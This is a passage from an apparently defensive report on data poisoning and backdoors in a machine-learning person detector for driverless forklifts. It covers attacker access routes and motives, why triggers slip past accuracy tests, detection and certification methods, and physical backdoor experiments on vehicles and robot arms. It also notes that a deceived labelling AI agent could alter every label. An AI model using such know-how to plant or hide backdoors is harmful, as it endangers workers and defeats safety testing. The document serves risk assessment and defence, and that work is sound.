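| Cameras and recordings | Warehouse staff, technicians | 500 images by appearing in them, or 25,000 by replacing a site's files | Staged scenes stay visible, but replaced files may leave no trace | No known case |
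| Labelling | Contractors, reviewers, platform staff | 5,000 labels for a contractor, 50,000 for a reviewer | Usually by account, though logging can be poor | Incident: spam for pay at Scale AI |
| Shared or purchased datasets | Uploaders, sellers | From a few images to the whole dataset | Often little from before the download | Demonstration: a poisoned robot arm, without an upload |
| Simulated data | Simulator engineers, makers of digital models | Every image that uses the altered part | Usually an edit history | No known case |
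| Storage and training servers | Engineers, administrators, intruders | All 200,000 images and labels | Logs, which an administrator may be able to edit | Incidents: theft of prompts and access tokens |
| Hardware and firmware | Manufacturers, intruders with deep access | Everything on a server, or the finished model | Possibly none that ordinary security tools can see | Demonstrations on models, not on training data |
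| Downloaded models | The model's publisher | The network that the supplier starts from | Depends on the publisher | Demonstration: Weight2Shell |
| Retraining from customers' data | Customers' staff | About 1,100 images and labels a year | Site, and probably login | Incidents at web services, none known in industry |
| AI agents | Whoever instructs or deceives the agent | All 200,000 labels | Possibly under an engineer's name | Demonstration: an altered local model |

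The routes that give one person the most control over the training data mostly involve working for the supplier or getting into its computers. Many more people can reach the data through work such as labelling, but each of them controls much less of it.

### Closed, outsourced and retrained pipelines

The number of people who can reach a detector's training data depends on how the supplier builds it. Suppose that in a closed project, ten engineers film and label everything themselves and train the model once. If the supplier outsources the labelling, 40 contractors, four reviewers and three administrators at the labelling platform can also reach the data. If it also retrains the product after deployment, so can the warehouse workers who clear stops, say ten at each of 60 sites.

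| | Closed | Outsourced | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can alter any training data | 10 | 57 | 657 |
| People who can alter 1,000 or more images and their labels | 10 | 13 | 613 |
| When the opportunity ends | At release | At release | When the supplier stops retraining |

With outsourcing, almost six times as many people have access, but only three of those added control both images and labels. The contractors and reviewers can change only labels. Retraining makes a much larger difference, because every year it gives the same 600 people limited control of both.

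If each of $n$ people has the same small chance $q$ of misusing this access in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-q)^n \approx nq.$$

On that assumption, the outsourced project is 1.3 times as exposed as the closed one, and the retrained product is about 61 times as exposed. In practice, an engineer and a warehouse worker will not have the same $q$, and the worker has to keep up the deception for most of a year, while an engineer could finish in an afternoon. The factor of 61 therefore better describes the growth in opportunity than the growth in risk.

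The closed project still has weaknesses. All ten engineers can alter everything, and nobody outside the team sees the data. The team may also rent a server or, like many practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed, start from a network that someone else trained.

An outsourced supplier may also not know that the number is 57. Labelling companies can subcontract, and Saeeda and colleagues found that information gets lost when work passes between companies. CISA and its partners note that a foreign business may have to obey its own government against a customer's interests, which adds people the supplier has never met.

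A project that uses AI agents can look more closed than it is. If one labelling agent replaced the 40 contractors and four reviewers, only 13 people would have direct access, but a single successful attack on the agent could change every label.

A product can also move from one column to another without anyone deciding to move it. The supplier might film and label the data for the first version itself, hire contractors when the second needs more images, and use customers' stops as labels for the third because they cost nothing. An assessment of who could access the first version's training data would no longer apply to the third.

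## Who would poison a safety component, and why not do something easier?

A supplier can count the people who have access to its training data but can only guess at $q$, the chance that one of them misuses that access in a given year. Practitioners who dismiss poisoning often think $q$ is practically zero because they can't imagine who would bother.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that for a real attacker, poisoning a dataset is one possible means to some other goal. Someone attacking the forklift detector might want to injure a worker, halt the warehouse, collect a ransom or ruin a supplier. Whether poisoning is a sensible choice depends on the goal and on the attacker's other options.

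### The plausible attackers

| Attacker | Motive | Likely access | Patience | Need for deniability | Need to control timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved employee | Revenge | Everything, for an engineer | Weeks or months | High, because the employer knows who had access | Low |
| Labelling worker | Low pay, fear of losing the job to automation | The labels in one batch | As long as the contract lasts | Moderate, because bad work can pass for carelessness | Low |
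| State service | Sabotage prepared for a future crisis | Whatever it can steal, or a planted worker can reach | Years | High | High |
| Extortionist | Money | A stolen login | Weeks or months | High for their identity, but the victim has to know about the threat | High |
| Competitor | Sales | A bribed or planted employee | Months | Very high | Moderate, for instance before a big contract |
| Opponent of AI | Stopping or discrediting the technology | Public data, unless they work in the industry | Varies | Low for someone who wants publicity | Low |

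These entries are judgements, because there are too few known cases of poisoning to build profiles from.

Poisoning gives an attacker poor control over timing. Someone who alters the forklift data has to wait for the supplier to train the detector, test it, get it certified and sell it. A year or two may pass before a truck with the poisoned detector encounters a person. A backdoor gives the attacker some control over timing, but only if somebody can bring the trigger to the truck.

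### The objection from easier attacks

Most of these attackers could do harm more easily in other ways. A technician who services the forklifts could choose a truck and damage its brakes the same day. An intruder with the supplier's passwords could encrypt its files. Someone who wants a backdoor probably has to prepare hundreds or thousands of images and hope that the supplier trains on them.

Researchers have described how an attacker could alter a medical scan so that a model gives the wrong diagnosis. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, respond that anyone able to do this undetected could change the patient's medical record instead, with much less effort. They also argue that an attacker who needs to modify a lot of data to poison a model would probably do better to spend the effort elsewhere.

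To learn what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues studied the logs of a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, and in July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that looked like possible attempts to fool the classifiers, then worked out how each one had confused the detector.

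The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used tricks like these for decades. The researchers saw little that resembled the optimised attacks in the academic literature, although they could not rule such attacks out.

They also studied a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. One contestant working alone managed it in 12 days, using 608 test queries. The winning pair needed 320 queries but submitted their solution on the last of the competition's 42 days. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took less effort, though it may well have taken more working time.

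Papers on poisoning similarly overlook the attacker's effort when they count only poisoned images. A script can change 2,000 image files in a public dataset in a few seconds, but a person could need months to get 2,000 convincing warehouse photographs into a supplier's private dataset. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that 27% did not mention cost at all. In a 2023 talk on the work, they added that only three gave a figure in dollars, and that none of the measurements included human effort.

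This evidence only partly supports the objection. The case studies are about evasion, and phishers are after money. A phisher whose page fails can put up another the next day, so simple methods that work occasionally are good enough, whereas a saboteur inside a supplier may get only one attempt. The objection also assumes that the easier attack would achieve the same thing, but an attacker might want something that damaging a brake would not achieve.

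### What poisoning offers that a damaged brake does not

One advantage of poisoning data is that the damage can be delayed. If a departing engineer wipes a server after a quarrel, the employer knows whom to suspect. The same engineer could leave behind altered data that reaches customers a year later, when colleagues have forgotten the quarrel.

Poisoning is also easier to deny. A cut brake hose is obviously sabotage, whereas a missing box around a kneeling worker looks like an honest mistake, and large datasets contain plenty of those. (A visible trigger with a consistently wrong label is harder to explain away.)

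A successful backdoor is in every truck the supplier sells, whereas a saboteur with a spanner has to visit the trucks one at a time. Malicious code in a software update or a swapped parameter file would also reach every truck, but poisoning has the advantage of surviving inspection. Reviewers can read code, and they can detect a swapped file by comparing it with the approved version. With poisoning, the approved version is itself poisoned, and nobody can tell by reading it how the detector will respond to a particular armband.

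The claim that poisoning is harder to trace is less convincing. Altered labels stay in the dataset, often beside the account name of the person who entered them, and a contractor can't go back a year later to remove them. The attacker is relying on nobody suspecting the data, because investigators who do may find better evidence there than in a damaged brake.

A simple calculation shows when these advantages would outweigh the extra effort. Suppose success is worth $B$ to the attacker and the method succeeds with probability $s$. It costs effort $C$, and with probability $r$ it gets the attacker caught, at a cost of $L$. The method is then worth

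$$V = sB - C - rL.$$

Poisoning beats the easier method when

$$(r_{\text{easy}} - r_{\text{poison}})\,L > (s_{\text{easy}} - s_{\text{poison}})\,B + (C_{\text{poison}} - C_{\text{easy}}).$$

The left side is the attacker's gain from being harder to catch, and the right side is the loss in reliability plus the extra effort required.

Suppose revenge is worth 10 to an aggrieved engineer (all the numbers here are invented). Wiping the supplier's storage succeeds 90% of the time, requires 0.1 in effort and gets the engineer caught 60% of the time. Poisoning succeeds 10% of the time, requires 2 in effort and gets the engineer caught 10% of the time. Poisoning is the better method only if the harm of being caught exceeds 19.8. At that level, both methods have an expected value of about −3, so the engineer would do better to do nothing.

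If poisoning succeeded half the time, it would be the engineer's best option whenever the penalty for being caught was between 11.8 and 30. To be attractive, poisoning therefore has to be fairly reliable as well as hard to catch, which favours attackers who control both images and labels.

### Employees and labelling workers

The objection that an attacker would choose something easier than poisoning largely fails for a labelling contractor, who may be thousands of kilometres from any forklift that uses the component and have no access to the supplier's servers. Entering wrong labels is the easiest way for the contractor to cause harm, and it can take less effort than labelling correctly.

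One practitioner surveyed by Grosse and colleagues reported that labelling staff at a partner company felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models. This suggests that some labellers have a motive for sabotage and act on it, but it is a single anonymous reply. The practitioner didn't say what the models were for or describe anyone trying to produce a particular error, and stalling is not poisoning. Workers who resent automation can protest with generally bad labels, which amounts to indiscriminate poisoning.

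A contractor who wanted to plant a hidden fault would have a harder task. Raff and colleagues list being hired as a labeller among the ways to poison a dataset, but note that the labeller must produce enough bad labels to matter without getting caught. The contractor would also have to care which product the data was for, and someone angry about pay has little reason to want a stranger in a warehouse injured.

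Employees have more options. In 2024, for example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to a company statement quoted by Futurism. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company dates the tampering to June and July and blames the intern's dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August.

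The intern apparently attacked code. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) cites a local news report that the intern exploited a flaw in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to inject destructive code into models that colleagues were using. Training became unstable and the results fell short of expectations.

Accounts of the damage differ widely. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gives a headline figure of $10 million, and TechNode mentions a message claiming losses in the tens of millions. ByteDance sued for about $1.1 million. The intern's alleged target is also unclear. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case* (2024) reports an allegation that it was the infrastructure for training large language models, but ByteDance had earlier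 said that its large models were not involved.

If the allegations are true, an insider sabotaged a company's AI training for up to two months over a grievance about resources, which counts against the idea that nobody would have a strong enough motive. But the intern reportedly attacked the code, not the data, which supports the objection that an attacker would choose something easier than poisoning. The sabotage caused general disruption to a research project, which colleagues could see in the training results, and nobody alleges that it planted a hidden fault or put people in danger.

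An aggrieved engineer at the forklift supplier would benefit from the delay and deniability that poisoning offers, particularly if the engineer is about to leave. Most people in that position probably want their employer to suffer soon and visibly, so they would choose something quicker. The exception would be someone who is careful and patient, has access to both images and labels, and doesn't mind who gets hurt. There can't be many such people in a team of ten, but the supplier can't be sure there are none.

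### State services

Poisoning makes the most sense for states. A state service can wait for years, and it may face serious consequences if someone traces an attack back to it. It can also get round the limit on what one labeller can do by using several. If it placed ten people among the forklift supplier's 40 contractors, together they would handle 50,000 training images, a quarter of the total.

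The clearest sign that a government might attack a safety system is Triton, malware that intruders installed in 2017 on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut down part of a plant when conditions become dangerous. According to the US Justice Department, the intruders designed the malware so that the safety system would fail to protect the plant while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the controllers twice triggered an emergency shutdown. In 2022 the department unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

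Triton shows that somebody with considerable resources was willing to disable equipment whose only purpose is to prevent disasters. The intruders broke into a working plant and changed its controllers directly, rather than corrupting them during manufacture, and the attack didn't involve machine learning. This let them choose the target and, had the malware worked, probably the moment as well. An attacker who poisons a component can choose neither unless somebody can present the trigger at the right place and time.

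A forklift is also an odd target for a government. A detector on port cranes or trains would be more attractive, because a state might want to stop traffic during a crisis. A backdoor could do this by making the detector falsely detect people. Nobody would need to be injured, and the first few stoppages would look like ordinary false alarms, so the state could exploit poisoning's deniability. However, someone would still have to place the trigger in view of each detector.

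The Binance theft shows how patient a well-resourced group can be. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes the exchange's account of the attack:

- In June, an employee who worked on the software for storing cryptocurrency downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who was on the team.
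- In September, another engineer went through interviews for an invented job, including a video meeting with the chief executive of a fictitious company, and downloaded malicious code.
- On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the computers of two developers on the storage team.
- Nine days later they began moving the money, and continued for nearly four hours.

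Binance also said that it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats that year. People who can spend almost five months working to gain access to a few developers' computers could presumably spend as long trying to reach a supplier's training data.

But this was a theft and involved no poisoning. After months of patience, the thieves earned an enormous sum within hours, and they had no need to hide what they had done once the money was gone. Sabotaging a safety component would take similar skill, take longer and earn nothing, so a group that exists to raise money would have no reason to try it. Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that even states have limited resources. A service that can already break into a port's control system may see little reason to spend two years on its crane detectors.

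### Extortionists and competitors

Poisoning is a poor tool for extortion. An extortionist has to convince the supplier that the detector contains a backdoor, which probably means demonstrating the trigger. The supplier could then warn its customers, search the training data for the pattern and train a clean version. Someone with the same access could instead encrypt the supplier's files and demand a ransom the next day, using methods criminals already know how to profit from.

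An extortionist could also falsely claim to have poisoned the data, which is more plausible than a real attack because the threat could work without altering any images. If the supplier had no records to disprove the claim, it might have to stop selling the detector while it investigated.

Apruzzese and colleagues give an example of why the size of the victim's loss is a bad guide to the attacker's motive. Criminals get past a company's malware detector and hold one of its customers to ransom. If the customer pays, the criminals gain the ransom, while the detector's maker may lose very little. With poisoning, the victim could lose far more than the attacker gains. Injuries and a recall might cost the forklift supplier €50 million, but the attacker would receive none of it unless somebody paid a ransom.

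A competitor could at least win some of the supplier's lost customers, although it would share them with every other manufacturer. It needs deniability more than anyone else in the table, since exposure could send its managers to prison and end the company, and that makes poisoning look suitable. But a dangerous fault in one company's forklifts could frighten buyers away from all driverless forklifts, including the competitor's.

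If a competitor did poison the data, it would more likely aim to make the detector perform slightly worse and fail its certification tests. This would delay the supplier without hurting anyone, but indiscriminate poisoning like this requires altering a lot of data. Bribing an employee to hand over the supplier's designs, or hiring its best engineers (which is legal), would usually bring a more certain benefit.

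### Opponents of AI

Some people openly want to poison AI models on principle. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a campaign that began in January 2026. On its website, the organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They give website owners links to faulty data, such as code with logic errors, to hide in their pages. They hope that AI companies' web crawlers will collect the data and that the companies will train on it.

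Some people therefore have an ideological motive to poison models. It is unknown whether the campaign has damaged any model, and AI companies may be able to filter out the faulty data. The campaign also targets models that learn from the web, so a supplier that records its own warehouse images would not collect the faulty data, though it might be exposed indirectly through a language model that its engineers use to write code.

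A source told The Register that the campaign's organisers work for major US AI companies. If so, they may already have some access to their employers' systems, but the campaign asks other people to publish bad data. Someone who wants to turn the public against AI gains little from a fault that looks like an accident, unless they later reveal that it was deliberate.

A more extreme opponent might reason that a series of accidents would discredit driverless machines, especially if nobody suspected sabotage. Such a person would value the delay and deniability that poisoning offers. This is speculation, and arranging for warehouse workers to be crushed is morally far worse than publishing buggy code.

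### Does a lack of reports mean a lack of attacks?

None of these incidents is a confirmed poisoning of a safety-critical industrial model. A brief search of news from 2026 turned up demonstrations and warnings, such as the hardware tampering Geller described, but no confirmed case. The search could easily have missed a case reported only in a trade journal or court file.

Published incident reviews don't settle the question. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". A factory's accident report would be unlikely to contain either phrase, and they did not report a search for poisoning.

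Raff and colleagues drew mainly on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. They looked for poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge of the model and found no examples. They list two cases under poisoning with full knowledge, but nobody altered training data in either. One is a leak of a face-recognition service's data and code, and the other is a printed patch for a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition.

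The study also left out cases that relied only on human effort, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay. That makes sense for a study of sophisticated attacks on machine learning, but it would also exclude a contractor who enters wrong labels, which is one of the more plausible ways to poison an industrial dataset.

An attack becomes public only if someone notices the fault, traces it to tampered data and then publishes the finding. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 20% and 50%. The chance $d$ that an attack becomes public is then 5%. If there have been $m$ attacks, the chance that none of them has become public is

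$$(1-d)^m.$$

The chance of no reports is about 60% for 10 attacks and about 5% for 60. With these invented numbers, a lack of reports would be strong evidence against 60 attacks and weak evidence against 10.

The real chances are unknown, but there are reasons to think that $d$ is low. A backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no accidents, so a state could have one in place today without any sign. Tracing an attack is difficult even when the evidence is available. Apruzzese and colleagues had the suspicious phishing pages, yet concluded that the only way to be certain how someone had made a page was to ask the attacker.

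Companies may also prefer to keep quiet. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but did not confirm this publicly until October. Binance published its account within five days, but it could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion. A supplier that found altered labels before anyone was hurt could correct them, retrain the detector and tell nobody.

There also haven't been many targets. The rules for certifying machine learning are still unsettled, so few certified components can have been in service long enough for anyone to poison one and for the fault to show.

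## Would a poisoned component pass safety testing and cause harm?

To cause harm, a backdoor in the forklift detector would have to pass the supplier's tests and then get past everything else on the truck that can prevent a collision. Ordinary tests are bad at finding backdoors. If the backdoor passes them, the risk of injury depends mostly on whether the truck has another way to stop that doesn't rely on the same data.

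### What a perfect test result supports

Suppose a detector fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough trials that a detector failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

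It takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the forklift detector made no mistakes on its 10,000 test images, that would support a rate below about 1 in 3,300.

The trials must be independent, and ten frames from the same second of video are closer to one trial than to ten. The trials must also resemble operating conditions, because $p$ is an average over whatever scenes the supplier sampled.

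Suppose the trigger that makes a poisoned detector miss a person is an armband with a certain pattern, which appears in one warehouse scene per million. A test set of 10,000 images would then have a 99% chance of containing no such scene. The supplier would need about 3 million images for a 95% chance of including even one, and a single missed person would not look like sabotage. An attacker, however, can produce the trigger deliberately by having somebody wear the armband into the warehouse.

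The trigger would be far more common in the test set if the attacker altered images before the supplier set some aside for testing. With 2,000 poisoned images among all 210,000, about 95 would end up in the test set. Catching the attack would then depend more on who labels the test set than on how large it is. If an honest person labels those images, the test shows that the detector missed about 95 people who were all wearing the same odd armband, which exposes the attack. If the attacker also controls the test labels, those images are labelled "empty" and the test counts the detector's misses as correct answers.

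### Which poisoning ordinary tests reveal

Ordinary accuracy tests tend to reveal indiscriminate poisoning, but more clearly in some models than in others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, random wrong labels on 20% of the training images lowered a logistic classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits from about 90% to 83%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 percentage points. A tester without a cleanly trained version for comparison would probably miss such a small loss, but the attack achieves very little if the model still meets its accuracy requirement on untampered test data.

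Accuracy gave little warning of the backdoors in the same experiments, most of which cost the model less than one percentage point.

Poisoning aimed at one group of people falls in between. In an invented example, 5,000 people appear in the forklift test images and the clean detector misses 50 of them. Twenty of the 5,000 are kneeling, and a poisoned detector misses 18 of those. The total rises to about 68 misses and the detection rate falls from 99% to 98.6%, which might still pass. An engineer who counts kneeling people separately would see 18 misses out of 20. Separate counts work for any group the engineers think of checking, but they are unlikely to think of people with a particular armband.

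In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 plant-monitoring detectors on recordings from a water-treatment testbed. These detectors learn what normal readings look like and raise an alarm at anything else. The researchers added attack records to the supposedly normal training data and measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

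Adding just 1% of attack records cut the score of the detector that did best on clean data from 0.88 to 0.44, and another's from 0.87 to 0.31. Four others, including some of the simplest, lost at most 0.07 even with 10% added. The three detectors with the highest clean scores were all among the fragile ones, so a plant that chose its detector by test score alone could easily pick one that is vulnerable to poisoning.

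A fall to 0.44 would be hard to miss in testing if the test data were clean and contained known attacks. Ozbek and colleagues kept their validation and test data clean, but acknowledge that this may be optimistic because a mistake or intrusion in a real plant could affect all the data. They also tested the detectors with no plant attached, so the study doesn't show what a missed alarm would lead to.

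### Looking for poison in the training data

A supplier can also use the $3/p$ rule to decide how many training images to check for poisoning. If 2,000 of its 200,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 250 are poisoned, the sample has to be about 2,400 for the same chance.

Recognising a poisoned image is harder than selecting one for checking. If honest labellers get 5% of images wrong, a sample of 300 that includes 3 poisoned images will also include about 15 innocent mistakes. A reviewer could tell the poisoned images from the mistakes only by noticing that all three show the same armband.

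Human inspection mostly fails when the attacker has changed the images slightly and the labels are correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of these images.

Their own method, SAGE, starts from 22 images that an expert has verified: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two that the expert has confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on other photographs measures how similar any two images are. Each remaining training image $i$ then gets a score

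$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 if verified image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight $w_{ij}$ grows with the similarity of the two images. SAGE deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

On CIFAR-10, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and reduced the success rate of three targeted attacks to 5% or less. It deleted at most 2% of the training set, although between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. On a dataset with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned images, but removing them still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. The method was less effective against backdoors. Four that had worked about 90% of the time or more still worked 13–46% of the time after cleaning.

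SAGE needs two confirmed poisoned images to start, so the forklift supplier would have to discover the attack before it could use SAGE to find the rest. SAGE might also delete the wrong images. When the verified clean images did not cover the classes evenly, it discarded 1,500–2,200 clean images instead of about 200. In a person detector's training set, the most unusual clean images may well be the rare scenes that matter most, such as a worker half hidden behind a pallet.

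### Proving a limit on the damage

A supplier that can't find poisoned training data might try to prove that a small amount would not matter. Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees that a model's answer on a given input would stay the same however an attacker altered up to $n$ training examples.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, do this by following a range for every parameter instead of a single value. At each training step $t$, they work out the smallest and largest update, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, that the attacker could cause. With learning rate $\alpha$, the range becomes

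$$\left[\theta_L^{(t)},\ \theta_U^{(t)}\right] = \left[\theta_L^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\Delta_U^{(t)},\ \ \theta_U^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\Delta_L^{(t)}\right].$$

After the last step, every model the attacker could have produced lies within these ranges. If all these models give the same answer on an input, the attacker could not have changed that answer.

The ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation uses the worst case for each parameter separately, and no single set of altered examples could produce all the worst cases at once. The excess width grows with every step. For a model with ten parameters, 128 training examples and one flipped label, the quick version of the method took about two seconds and gave ranges with a combined width of 340. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a combined width of 15.

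The bounds also get weaker as models grow. The largest examples that Sosnin and colleagues report involve fine-tuning only the last part of a network:

- They trained the final layer of a small network to recognise abnormal eye scans, using batches with 3,000 scans of a new condition. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 of the 3,000 could have wrong labels.
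- They fine-tuned the last layers of a network that steers a car from camera images. The guaranteed steering error grew with the number of labels the attacker could alter, and how fast it grew depended heavily on the size of each alteration.

The first result is encouraging for a supplier worried about careless or dishonest labellers. The effect of a backdoor is much harder to bound, because the proof must also allow for changes to the test image. On the same eye scans, allowing for tiny changes at test time lowered the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%, even without poisoning.

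A developer can get stronger guarantees by splitting the training data into many parts, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote. One altered example can affect only one model, so an attacker has to alter at least 100 examples to overturn a lead of 200 votes. In the comparison by Sosnin and colleagues, this approach took 3,000 models and about 20 hours for handwritten digits, while their own method took a few seconds. Splitting the forklift supplier's data 3,000 ways would leave about 67 images per model, far too few to train a person detector.

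The worst possible poisoning attack can be found exactly only for very small problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* reports finding it for a single linear layer trained on 100 examples, but within an hour the solver could prove that no attack was worse only when five or fewer labels were flipped. Better software may not help much. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that measuring a dataset's robustness to changed labels is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method stays fast as such problems grow. They calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

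Researchers have also extended certificates to language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports guarantees about an AI agent's choice of software tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. No comparable guarantee appears to exist for a full-size person detector against the few hundred to few thousand altered images a backdoor would probably need.

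### Backdoors on real machines

Most backdoor experiments end with a wrong label on a screen. A few have gone as far as a moving machine.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used two traffic cones as the trigger, one standing and one lying on its side, in a set position next to the lane. (This is a different group from the one behind SAGE.) They altered between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and trained four types of lane detector. They scored each detector on 50 clean images and 50 with the cones, measuring the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction the detected lane would send it.

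On clean images, the poisoned detectors had an average error between 0.5° and 2.8°, practically the same as unpoisoned detectors, so all of them would have passed an accuracy test on normal roads. With the cones in view, their average error rose to between 16° and 26°. Twenty altered images increased the error almost as much as 100 did.

The researchers then put backdoored detectors on two real vehicles. On one of them, a small unmanned vehicle, the detector mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one. The vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees, and nothing else on board stopped it in time. The collision shows that the attack can work, but Han and colleagues present the road tests as pictures and videos without saying how many attempts they made, so its success rate on the road is unknown. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) criticises earlier work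 of this kind for covering only static scenes with fixed viewpoints and conditions.

In the experiment closest to a factory setting, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained two commercial robot arms to sort screws and pack parts, using recorded demonstrations of which they had altered five, or 10% (*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, September 2026). The trigger was an ordinary workshop object lying in view of the overhead camera. The arms completed their tasks in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs when the object was absent. When it was present, they did what the attacker wanted, such as dropping the item they were lifting, in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs.

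A dropped screw would not hurt anyone, but a dropped engine block could. The result is relevant to safety because the bad movement was smooth and stayed within the arm's limits on position, speed and force. A monitor that checks only those limits would not have stopped it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences on the sorting task, with five runs each. Retraining on additional clean data left the backdoor working in at least three runs. Removing suspicious objects from the camera image before the model received it restored correct sorting in all five. However, the paper also counts one successful attack among those five runs, which is hard to reconcile with that result. This defence assumes that the trigger is in the background, so it would not help against an armband on the person the machine must detect.

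Most research on poisoning driving systems does not test the attack in a vehicle. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) used a reflective material to trigger a backdoor in detectors based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The backdoor worked 93.5% of the time on real outdoor recordings and remained effective against models that combine lidar with a camera. The researchers tested the models in isolation, with no car acting on their output.

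*BadDreamer* (2026) follows the error one step further, into planning. It describes a backdoor in a model that predicts the next few seconds of road video, which a second model uses to plan the car's path. When the trigger, a rider, appeared, the clean system planned to move left to avoid the rider, while the backdoored system predicted an empty road and planned to drive straight on. The researchers did not count collisions or let the plan affect the scene. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger was the way nearby vehicles moved, so inspecting single images would not reveal it. However, the five driving agents were tested only in simulation.

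No one appears to have published a test of a backdoored detector on a machine that also has a certified independent stop, which is the case that matters most for industry.

### From a missed person to an injury

Before the forklift injures anyone, a person with the trigger has to be in its path, the detector has to miss that person until it is too late to brake, nothing else may stop the truck, and the collision has to be hard enough to injure. The expected number of injuries per year is therefore

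$$E = N \times P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{no other stop} \mid \text{miss}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{collision}),$$

where $N$ is the number of times a year that somebody with the trigger gets in a truck's way.

Published success rates exaggerate $P(\text{miss})$ if they are measured on single images. A detector that examines ten images a second gets 30 chances to detect a person in three seconds. If the trigger works on 90% of images and failures are independent, the chance of missing the person in all 30 is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. Successive images are very similar, so failures come in runs and the true figure is between 4% and 90%.

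Suppose, again using invented numbers, that it is 50%, that there are 100 encounters a year, and that half of all collisions cause injuries. If the truck has no other means of stopping, the expected number of injuries is 25 a year. Suppose the truck also has a laser scanner that uses no machine learning, halts the truck whenever anything is too close, and fails once in 1,000 times. The expected number then falls to 0.025 a year, or one injury in 40 years, even though the backdoor still works.

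A second camera would help much less if the supplier trained its detector on the same images, because that detector would have learned the same backdoor. If it misses 80% of the people that the first one misses, 20 injuries a year remain. The result for combined camera and lidar models also suggests that two sensors feeding one trained model are not independent safeguards.

#### What safeguards did in a driver-assistance system

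Nobody seems to have measured these effects for poisoning, but a study of altered inputs offers an analogy. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that follows traffic and keeps its lane automatically. They added errors to its steering, its perceived distance to the car in front, or both, basing their size on the errors that printed patches had caused in earlier experiments. Without safeguards, every simulated drive ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

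| Safeguard | Wrong distance | Wrong steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking that uses the altered data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

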